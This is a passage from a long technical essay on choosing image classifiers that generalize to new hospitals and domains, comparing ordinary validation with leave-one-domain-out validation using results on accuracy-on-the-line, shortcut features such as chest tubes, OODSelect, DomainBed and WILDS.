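1. The probit of 0.783 is 0.782.
2. The line gives 0.946 × 0.782 − 0.309 = 0.431.
3. Converting back, Φ(0.431) = 0.667, so the predicted accuracy is 66.7%.

Recht and colleagues had measured 67.0%. The same arithmetic works for their other models:

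| Model | Original test set | Predicted on new set | Measured on new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43.9% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 25.1% | 24.1% |

Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues prove that one appears in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with spread σ. In the new domain, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

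Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

Only the last term can move classifiers off the line. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d and the classifiers fall close to a line of slope α/γ.

The proof needs Δ to be unrelated to θ. If the new domain changes the feature the classifiers rely on, as Indiana did for networks that had learned to recognize hospitals, the last term can be large. The toy model also predicts an offset of about zero, which the ImageNet line doesn't have, so it shows how a line can arise but doesn't explain the lines that people have fitted.

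### Why this would make held-out domains redundant

If every held-out hospital has a line with a positive slope, a setting that does better on familiar images also does better at each held-out hospital, and therefore on average across hospitals. As long as the settings rank the same way whichever hospitals are in the training set, leave-one-domain-out validation picks the same winner as ordinary validation. With twenty settings and four hospitals, leave-one-domain-out validation takes 80 training runs instead of 20. Miller and colleagues likewise conclude that, where the pattern holds, the best model on familiar data is also the best choice for the new distributions.

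This view and the previous one disagree partly about how much a hospital favours one setting over another, which is the source of the lucky winners described earlier. If accuracy in ordinary validation and accuracy at new hospitals fall close to a line, this effect is close to zero. Leave-one-domain-out scores would then also rank the settings reliably, but they would add nothing to ordinary validation.

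### The line gives a ranking, not a level

Knowing that a line exists isn't enough to know its slope and offset, which differ even between very similar domains. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both attempts to recreate the CIFAR-10 test set from the same source of images. Given the slopes and offsets that Baek and colleagues report, a model that scores 90% in ordinary validation on CIFAR-10 should score 80.6% on CIFAR-10.1 and 75.7% on CIFAR-10.2.

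Fitting a line normally takes labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with that data can measure the model's accuracy directly. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for these labels by counting how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between networks followed one too, with nearly the same slope and offset. This let them predict new-domain accuracy to within about two points on average. But the method still needs unlabelled images from the new domain, so the company couldn't use it until the fifth hospital sent some.

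The case for ordinary validation is limited because ordinary validation doesn't measure how much accuracy drops at a hospital left out of training. Leaving out each of four hospitals in turn gives the company four such measurements, even if they are a poor sample.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on the line, the interesting ones are those above it. Taori and colleagues define a model's *effective robustness* as its accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on familiar data:

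ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁ and acc₂ are model f's accuracies on familiar and new data, and β is the fitted line converted back to ordinary accuracies. The line was fitted on a logit scale, which is very similar to the probit, to 78 models trained on standard ImageNet data without special robustness techniques. In the table above, ResNet-152 has an effective robustness of 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points.

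The definition separates two ways a model can do better in a new domain. It can move up the line by becoming more accurate everywhere, which ordinary validation detects, or it can rise above the line, which ordinary validation misses. Leave-one-domain-out validation can improve on the ranking only by finding models that rise above the line.

Taori and colleagues found few models that did better on shifted data than their ordinary test accuracy predicted. They tested 86 models with techniques meant to make them robust, such as training on distorted images, and most gained little or nothing on the natural shifts. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but it did not help reliably. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, a network trained on 11,000 classes of images scored 2.1 points above the accuracy predicted from its original test score, and several trained on a billion Instagram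 images scored about 1.5 points above their predictions. Another, trained on 300 million images, scored 0.2 points below its prediction.

Small deviations still matter when candidates are close. An R² near 1 across models with accuracies from 21% to 83% mostly shows that good models outperform bad ones. Two of the standard networks, Wide ResNet-101 and SE-ResNet-152, scored 78.9% and 78.7% on ImageNet. Their effective robustness was −0.9 and +0.5, so SE-ResNet-152 was about a point ahead on the new images. That difference is close to the smallest that 10,000 test images can resolve, but the final choice is often between models about this close.

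### How well familiar accuracy predicts on DomainBed

ImageNet models were trained on one broad dataset, whereas the company trains on several distinct domains. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) studied a situation closer to the company's in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 networks by ERM on three DomainBed datasets (Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS), with 100 random hyperparameter settings for each choice of training domains. They examined which measurements predicted a network's error on a new domain.

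They scored each measurement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Error on familiar domains averaged 0.71, with 0.74 on Rotated MNIST, 0.73 on PACS and 0.63 on VLCS. If the errors were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.71 would mean that whichever of two randomly chosen networks does better on familiar data also does better on new data about 76% of the time. That is useful, but the relationship is far looser than the linear ones for ImageNet.

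Vedantam and colleagues also tested an older theory, which bounds the error in a new domain by the sum of three terms:

new-domain error ≤ familiar error + distance between domains + λ

The distance reflects how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart from the network's internal features, and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Without λ, which can't be computed without labels from the new domain, the distance measures had rank correlations of about 0.15 or less. On the same normal assumption, a measure with a correlation of 0.15 picks the better of two networks about 55% of the time. The correlations are probably this low because a network's features can reveal the domain and still separate the classes correctly in both, so a large distance doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

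The network's uncertainty on unlabelled images from the new domain was the best single predictor, at 0.73. But it beat error on familiar domains only on Rotated MNIST, and did worse on the two photo and art datasets. Error on familiar domains is therefore a hard baseline to beat. None of the measures compared with it was a leave-one-domain-out score, however, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary validation would match one.

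### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions themselves. The most awkward is the tumour dataset from WILDS, where the new domain is a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new one. R² was 0.40, and averaging each model over ten training runs left it at 0.39, so random variation between training runs wasn't the main cause. Varying the colours of the training images to imitate different stains raised R² to 0.77. The weak fit may be partly because the test images come from only ten slides. When the researchers imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few pictures, the fit also got much worse.

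The wildlife photos show that the validation set has to be properly separate from the training set. An early version of that dataset assigned photos to the two sets at random. Cameras take photos in bursts, so near-copies appeared in both. Scores on familiar cameras were nearly all high, while scores on new cameras varied widely. The correlation between the two scores became much clearer once the dataset's designers split the photos by date.

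Pretraining can also change the line. On the wildlife photos, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, although both followed the same line on the satellite images. A company comparing models with different pretraining therefore can't assume they share a line. Some artificial corruptions also broke the pattern. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.44, against 0.93 for noise with the same statistical structure as the images. There is no such line for inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model.

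These results are weakest for the kind of shift the company most needs to predict, a move to a fifth hospital. The fits were tightest on rebuilt test sets and other data similar to the training data. Among the natural shifts, they were loosest for new cameras and an actual new hospital, the shifts most like that move. All the models also date from 2021 or earlier and work on images.

### The reply to critics

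Critics cite Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, who found that models with equal accuracy on familiar data can differ widely on new data. Miller and colleagues answer that this evidence is mixed. Models with similar ImageNet accuracy do differ widely on some of the image corruptions D'Amour and colleagues tested, but accuracy on ObjectNet still follows ImageNet accuracy fairly well. Of the two medical examples, Miller and colleagues accept the one on eye images. In the skin-image example, only one of four tests reached significance (p = 0.03), without correction for multiple tests.

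A defender of ordinary validation can add that scatter around the line only makes the choice of model less certain. Choosing by accuracy on familiar data is systematically wrong only if the line slopes downward, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. That requires a spurious correlation strong enough to outweigh everything else a better model has learned. Colored MNIST has such a correlation by design, but in real data these reversals seemed rare. All eight slopes that Baek and colleagues list are positive, including the one for the tumour images (0.37, with a very poor fit).

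Eight image datasets, two of them artificially corrupted, are weak evidence that reversals are rare. Reversals also don't need an unusual cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

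## The case that benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts

Reversals may look rare because the benchmarks used to look for them leave out the shifts that cause them. If a test domain contains the same shortcut as the training domains, a model that relies on the shortcut does well in both, and accuracy on the line appears no matter how fragile the model is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the standard benchmarks are like this. They point out that ERM often gets the best out-of-distribution accuracy on these benchmarks, even though it does nothing to avoid spurious correlations. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if it is meant to test robustness to spurious correlations but contains no shift under which relying on one lowers accuracy.

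Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Researchers trained a model to recognize collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The model learned to look for the tube, which the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have yet.

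### How far a shortcut has to change

Suppose a network extracts two numbers from each X-ray, one for how collapsed the lung looks and one for how much the image seems to show a tube. In the training hospitals, both numbers average +1 for patients with a collapsed lung and −1 for everyone else, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The network adds the lung number to w times the tube number and reports a collapsed lung if the sum is positive. If half the patients have a collapsed lung, and the tube number averages +b and −b for the two groups at a new hospital, then

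accuracy = Φ((1 + wb)/√(1 + w²))

| Strength of the tube's link to the label (b) | Lung only (w = 0) | Tube at half weight (w = 0.5) | Tube at equal weight (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training hospitals) | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.1% | 74.9% | 63.8% |

At b = 0.8, the networks that use the tube lose accuracy, but all the networks rank in the same order as at the training hospitals. An engineer who saw only this hospital would conclude that using the tube helps. The equal-weight network falls behind the lung-only network once b drops below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At that strength the tube still points toward the correct label, but it is a much noisier signal than before, and the network still gives it as much weight as the lung.

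An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes when a new domain reveals that a model relies on a non-causal feature. This happens if the feature's correlation with the label reverses in the new domain, or if its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. They show that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy don't have a strong positive correlation on benchmarks with such a reversal.

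If b is 1 at all four of the company's hospitals, leave-one-domain-out validation gives the equal-weight network 92.1% each time. Because the average is high and the hospitals don't differ, the forecast for a fifth hospital would be high, with a narrow range. But an emergency department might use the network on patients before treatment. For those with a collapsed lung, the tube number averages −1 and cancels the lung number, so the network would miss half of them. The lung-only network would miss 16%.

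The line can persist even when a shortcut does harm. For example, two networks might give the tube equal weight while one reads lungs half as well, so that its lung number averages only ±0.5. That network scores 85.6% in the training hospitals and 50.0% at a hospital with b = −0.5, while the other scores 92.1% and 63.8%. The tube hurts both networks badly, but the one that was better on familiar data is still better on new data. The line breaks only if the models differ in how much they use the shortcut. Anyone who checks a benchmark by looking for the line therefore needs a varied collection of models, or they may dismiss a test that does expose shortcuts.

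### The audit of existing benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, including Civil Comments, a set of two million comments from news sites. They found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets, and so judge those datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They list a few that they consider well specified. To find more, they suggest looking for natural interventions, in which an outside event such as a pandemic changes how features relate to labels.

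*OoD-Bench* (2022) had already described this imbalance. It distinguishes *diversity shift*, in which new domains contain kinds of input that were missing from training, from *correlation shift*, in which a feature's link to the label changes, and reports that researchers had worked mostly on datasets dominated by diversity shift. *NICO++* (2023) even presents it as a strength that its image dataset has the most change in inputs between domains and the least change in how inputs relate to labels. This is reasonable if the aim is a test that a good method can pass, since no method can prepare for arbitrary changes in what the labels mean. But it may also exclude the broken shortcuts that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues want a benchmark to contain.

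ERM is easier to beat on datasets built around a shortcut. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the kind of bird, and in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, a label correlates with gender. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ERM of 38.9% and 49.5% on versions of these two datasets. The winning method trains on a few unlabelled images from the new domain, and the company has no such images. Most of the other methods in the comparison helped little, and some did worse than ERM. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) also found, in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, that the best method differs between datasets of this kind.

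Stanford HAI summarizes the resulting advice as preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, being wary of averages across datasets, and selecting models on evaluations that reflect the intended deployment. The first and last recommendations can conflict. If shortcuts rarely reverse between real hospitals, a benchmark chosen because accuracy on the line fails there will probably underestimate a model's accuracy at the next hospital. Such a benchmark can still help researchers find out whether a network relies on chest tubes. The audit can't show how often shortcuts reverse in practice, because it covers the datasets that researchers happened to collect.

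### Failures inside a good average

A hospital-wide average can also hide a harmful shift. Suppose 10% of the patients with collapsed lungs at a new hospital have no tube yet. The equal-weight network finds 87.9% of all the collapsed lungs there and the lung-only network finds 84.1%, so the equal-weight network scores higher overall even though it misses half of the untreated patients.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups like these in real benchmarks, using a search method that they call OODSelect. It works as follows:

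1. Train a large number of models on the usual training domains, varying the architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters. They trained between 710 and 4,200 per dataset.
2. Record each model's accuracy on familiar data, and whether it gets each example from the new domain right.
3. Search for a subset of S examples from the new domain on which the models that are better on familiar data do worse.

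The search gives every example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 when the models lie on a rising line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. A subset with a negative correlation may not exist.

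For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the same subset's Spearman rank correlation, which a few unusual models can't distort as easily.

| New domain | Examples | Pearson, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
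| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, one photo collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, one camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

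The chest X-rays are the most striking case. The models learned to detect any abnormality from four public collections, and the new domain was a fifth collection from a single institution. Salaudeen and colleagues' plot of the models gives correlations of 0.86 overall and −0.60 on the subset of 55,000, though their full results give −0.46 for that subset. The difference hardly matters, because the correlation on a subset of 50,000 is −0.83. In Terra Incognita, the correlation is 0.89 over all the photos from the new camera and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. That subset includes half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the photos left out look more like the training data, with bobcats centred in daylight.

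Salaudeen and colleagues say that rank correlations don't change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays and the comments. But the rank correlation is positive for the subsets in the table for PACS and the fifth hospital, and it is only −0.22 for the 1,000 Terra Incognita photos. A smaller subset from the fifth hospital, of 15,000 images, does reverse on both measures.

A correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the better models lose. Suppose one network beats another by two points over all the X-rays but loses to it by one point on 77% of them. It must then win by about 12 points on the other 23%, and a hospital might accept that trade. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, says the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent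 of the new data. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.3 shows only a mild tendency for better models to do worse.

### Would a search find a bad subset anywhere?

Salaudeen and colleagues split the models into three groups to guard against chance results. With 70,000 images, it seems a thorough search could always find some on which the good models happen to fail. They used 60% of the models to search for subsets of images, 20% to choose among the results, and the remaining 20% to compute the correlations they report. If a reversal occurred only by chance in the first group, it should disappear in the last.

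This is a good answer to the objection. If the chance of a correct answer never falls for any image as models get better on familiar data, it can't fall on average for any subset of images, however the subset is chosen. A clear reversal among fresh models therefore means that better models really do worse on some images. The models in the three groups still shared architectures, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with whole families kept apart, such as ResNets for the search and vision transformers for the final check. The correlations changed in strength, but the X-ray result held.

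They also compared their subsets with random ones and with the images that the models most often got wrong. For the chest X-rays, the correlations were:

| Images in subset | Found by the search | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| 25,000 | −0.98 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Random subsets behave like the whole dataset, as expected. Subsets of the hardest images mostly have correlations near zero. For the smallest of these subsets that is automatic, because the models all get every image wrong and so have no differences to correlate. Choosing the images that look least like the training data didn't reproduce the reversals either. The search found almost nothing on PACS, which is some evidence that it doesn't succeed on every dataset.

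None of this proves that spurious correlations cause the reversals. Mislabelled test images would have a similar effect, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. That may explain part of the −0.40 for the hardest 5,000 X-rays, but it is unlikely to explain a reversal across 50,000. Better models might also report abnormalities more readily and so make more errors on healthy patients. But the search did not just collect healthy patients, who make up 39% of the 55,000 images and 38% of the full set.

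Vision-language models can classify images from a written description without training on these datasets. On the same subsets, their correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour images. If wrong labels were the main cause, better vision-language models should have done worse on these images too, so it looks more likely that the other models picked up something from the particular training domains. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune, because these models may have seen the public datasets during training, and if they hadn't, both sets of images were new to them.

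The X-ray subset differs from the full set in sex, race, some conditions of the lung lining, and the presence of support devices such as tubes, according to patient records. Most datasets have no such records, and attempts to have a language model describe the subsets gave inconsistent results. Without a description, a subset is only a list of images, so the company can't tell which patients at the next hospital belong to it. The search also needs labelled images from the new domain and hundreds or thousands of trained models. With little extra work, the company can break down the score at each held-out hospital by the patient groups it has on record, since a single average per hospital can hide the same failures.

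In the conference proceedings version, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude only that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of pooling unlike examples. In all seven of these tests, an engineer could still use the correlation to choose the model with the best average at the next hospital, but it doesn't show which patients the model will get wrong.

### How model selection hides the trade-off

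The dispute over reversals predates OODSelect. In 2022, Florian Wenzel and colleagues published a large study of fine-tuned image models and reported no case in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues replied that such studies could miss these cases because of how researchers chose the models.

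They worked with the tumour images from WILDS. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten more seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They then repeated every run with a method that trains 24 classifiers at once and penalizes them for responding to the same features. Among the ordinary classifiers built on any one network, accuracy at the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy at the training hospitals rose, though accuracy at the training hospitals varied very little. The classifiers trained to differ covered a wider range and showed clearly that accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals and then fell.

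Next, Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, pooling all ten starting networks. The downward trends disappeared. The classifiers instead formed a vertical band, with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data and very different accuracy at the new hospital, as Wenzel and colleagues had found.

Ordinary validation filters models in the same way, discarding any that do worse on familiar data but better elsewhere. If a study selects models this way and finds no trade-off, that is weak evidence that none exists, because the selection removed the models that could have shown one.

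Teney and colleagues also tested standard training methods on five other datasets and found inverse correlations to some extent in four. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers that changes over time. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of the tumour data, since methods that build in extra knowledge of the task have beaten the team's best results on both the training hospitals and the new one.

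Some newer models show a trade-off as well. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on questions in which a spurious cue leads to the wrong answer. As the training set covered more kinds of cue, the models got better at questions with unfamiliar kinds of cue and worse at questions without spurious cues. On a test made up only of questions without spurious cues, the models that were easier to mislead would have scored higher.

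Sanyal and colleagues trained over 400 networks on satellite photos in which the type of building or land use was correlated with the region. When they gave each label a 50% chance of being corrupted and trained the networks until they fitted every label, networks that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on new data. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, but weaker, when the labels were corrupted and they stopped training before the networks had memorized the bad ones.

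Nothing meaningful in a photo can explain a wrong label, so a network has to fit it using irrelevant details, which can change in a new domain. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove that if these details shift in an unfavourable direction, an example that the shift could easily push across the decision boundary has at least a 1 − e^(−Γ) chance of being misclassified, where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features in use. In their simulations, larger datasets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data, because they contained more bad labels at the same error rate. The experiment's 50% corruption rate is far above what a careful hospital would produce, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not that it is common.

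### Equal scores, different models

Even when no trade-off exists, a validation score may fail to distinguish a sound model from a fragile one. Many solutions often score equally well on the training and validation data, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the engineer gets. D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification* in 2020.

In the X-ray example, a network that uses only the tube scores 84.1% in the training hospitals, the same as one that uses only the lung. At a hospital with b = −0.5, the tube network scores 30.9% and the lung network still scores 84.1%. If the tube's link to the label is the same at all four of the company's hospitals, the two networks tie in every round of leave-one-domain-out validation.

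Teney and colleagues cite a real case from language models. Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed in their random seeds and scored about the same on examples like those in their training data. But their scores varied widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words.

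HANS is a *stress test*, a set of inputs built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The company could make one for its X-ray classifier by collecting images of collapsed lungs without tubes and of healthy lungs with them. Someone has to suspect the tube first, whereas leaving out a hospital can reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. But the company can run the stress test on the finished model, which leave-one-domain-out validation never tests. That model may have learned a different solution from the networks that passed validation.

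## Does leave-one-domain-out validation choose better models?

The three views differ on whether leave-one-domain-out validation should choose better models than ordinary validation. Several researchers have compared the two methods by selecting models with each and testing them on a domain that was not used for selection.

### DomainBed's comparison

DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, was an early large comparison of training methods. The figures below come from its July 2020 version, which covers nine methods (the published version covers fourteen). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks and ran the whole study three times, with new random choices each time. The table gives ERM's accuracy on hidden test domains, in percent.

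| Dataset | Ordinary validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average of all seven | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

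Ordinary validation leads by 3.2 points on average, but about 2.5 of those points come from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the lead averages 0.8 points, which is small but fairly consistent. All nine training methods averaged worse on those six datasets under leave-one-domain-out validation, by 0.2 to 2.5 points, and all nine did worse on PACS. However, the nine results aren't independent, because every method ran on the same images.

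Ordinary validation didn't choose especially well either. On Terra Incognita, where the hidden domain is a new camera, the oracle's choice scored 5.5 points higher than ordinary validation's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that their result doesn't make ordinary validation the right way to tune a model.

Few researchers have repeated the comparison, because it takes so many experiments. According to *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022), evaluating one method on five datasets with leave-one-domain-out validation takes 61. The same paper gives DomainNet scores for MMD, a method that pushes a network's features to have the same distribution in every domain. MMD scored 39.4% with ordinary validation and 23.4% (±9.4) with leave-one-domain-out validation. In the July 2020 text, MMD lost only 0.1 points. The 16-point drop in the 2022 paper suggests that some of the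 searches selected a very poor setting.

### Colored MNIST, one hidden domain at a time

The cause of the large loss on Colored MNIST is easier to follow if we swap the names of the two colours, so that colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of images in the three domains, instead of 10%, 20% and 90%. Papers call these domains +90%, +80% and −90%.

Suppose +90% is the hidden domain, which leaves +80% and −90% for training. Leave-one-domain-out validation then goes like this:

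1. Train on +80% alone. Colour is right 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so the network learns colour. On −90%, it scores 10%.
2. Train on −90% alone. The network learns to predict the opposite of what the colour indicates, which is right 90% of the time. On +80%, it scores 20%.
3. Average the two scores, which gives 15%. A setting that learns nothing at all, perhaps because its learning rate is far too low, guesses and scores about 50%. It wins.
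4. Retrain the winner on both domains. Across the two together, colour agrees with the label in 45% of images, so it is nearly useless. A well-tuned network would now learn shape and score about 75% on the hidden domain. The winner still learns very little and scores about 50%.

The measured scores fit this account. ERM scored 46.0% on +90%, and five of the other eight methods scored between 49% and 51%. The next table covers all three cases.

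| Hidden domain | Best cue when training on the other two | ERM, ordinary validation | Validation score for learning colour, leave-one-domain-out | ERM, leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | Shape | 72.7% | 15% | 46.0% |
| +80% | Shape | 73.2% | 10% | 46.6% |
| −90% | Colour | 10.0% | 85% | 10.0% |

So leave-one-domain-out validation lost accuracy on the two domains where ordinary validation did well. Training on both remaining domains cancels out the colour cue, but each validation round trains on only one of them, where colour is the best cue available. The validation score therefore accurately measured how a network performs when trained on one domain, but was misleading about how a network with the same setting performs when trained on two.

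Both methods fail on −90%, even though a much better model was available. IRM reached 65.2% there with oracle selection, but 10.1% with ordinary validation and 10.0% with leave-one-domain-out validation.

In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) argue that the most accurate model on a validation set may not work everywhere, even if the set comes from a new domain, unless that domain is the target. They therefore choose among models by a statistical property of the network's internal features instead of by accuracy. Combined with a training method built around the same property, this selection rule gave accuracies of 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0% on the three domains. These results avoid the collapse to 10%, but they are not far above guessing and well below 75%. Because the authors also changed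 the training method, the results don't show how much the selection rule contributed.

Two training domains are the worst case for leave-one-domain-out validation. *OoD-Bench* used a separate validation domain instead, citing, among other reasons, the computation required and the amount of training data lost in each round when there are only two domains.

### Validation domains that stay fixed

A separate validation domain removes one of the problems in Colored MNIST. The engineer never trains on that domain, so they test the same model they validated instead of retraining on a different set of domains. This setup shows whether examples from an unfamiliar domain are better for choosing a model than examples from familiar ones, although it isn't leave-one-domain-out validation.

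Models chosen on new domains were slightly better in WILDS. Koh and colleagues tuned ERM on six datasets, using validation sets from either the training domains or new ones. Using new domains raised test performance from 65.8% to 70.3% for tumour images, from 29.8 to 31.0 for wildlife photos and from 31.9% to 32.8% for satellite images (measured in the worst region). It made no difference for wealth estimates, product reviews or Python code. None of the gains is large compared with the variation between training runs. For the tumour images, the standard deviation of accuracy at the new hospital was 4.9 points with one validation set and 6.4 with the other, so the gain of 4.5 points is less than two standard errors over ten runs.

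The gain on tumour images also came with a drop in accuracy at the training hospitals, from 98.7% to 93.2%. The standard deviation of that accuracy between runs rose from 0.1 to 5.2 points. A company that also plans to use the classifier at its original four hospitals might not accept that trade-off.

Koh and colleagues suggest that their result differs from DomainBed's because WILDS has many more domains, while DomainBed has a few that differ sharply, such as cartoons and photographs. They also mention differences in procedure. The number of domains can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain came from the tumour images, which had a single validation hospital, and there was no gain on the Python data, which had thousands of repositories.

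In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison with medical data. For one task, predicting deaths in intensive care, they trained on hospitals in three US regions, validated on hospitals with no recorded region and tested on hospitals in the South. For chest X-rays, they trained on two American collections, validated on a third and tested on one from Spain. The scores below are ERM's AUC in the test domain.

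| Task | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a validation domain |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| Eight findings on chest X-rays | 0.862 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.718 | 0.697 |
| Deaths, with a strong artificial shortcut added | 0.305 | 0.678 |

On the unmodified data, choosing models with the validation domain never improved ERM's score. Across all eight training methods and the three real tasks, choosing this way gave the lower score in 19 of 24 comparisons, although most differences were within the variation between repeats. The hospitals in the South were also a weak test, because a model trained elsewhere did as well there as one trained on southern patients.

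The last row is quite different because Zhang and colleagues gave the model an extra input, a copy of the correct answer with some of the copies flipped. They flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of the copies in the three training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 90% in the test domain. A model that relied on this shortcut scored very well in the training regions but badly in the validation domain, where the extra input was pure noise. Selecting models on the validation domain therefore recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance (ERM without the shortcut reached 0.871). When they weakened the shortcut by flipping 20% to 40% of the copies in the training regions, the advantage of selecting on the validation domain almost vanished (0.694 against 0.697).

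They deliberately placed the validation domain between the training and test domains, and they say the improvement was to be expected. The result shows that a well-placed validation domain can help, but it gives no reason to think that a hospital left out because it happens to be available will be well placed.

### A selection rule frozen before its test

A different rule for using the held-out scores might choose better models than the rules in all of these comparisons. In November 2026, Zaveri reported a test of one candidate, the frozen rule mentioned earlier. The development benchmarks were VLCS and Office-Home, and the test benchmarks were Terra Incognita and SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models.

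For each hidden domain, the rule chooses among 64 hyperparameter settings:

1. Rank the settings by ordinary validation and keep the top 16.
2. For each of those, leave out every training domain in turn. Take the average of the held-out scores and subtract their standard deviation, so that a setting loses credit for uneven performance.
3. Pick the setting with the highest result.

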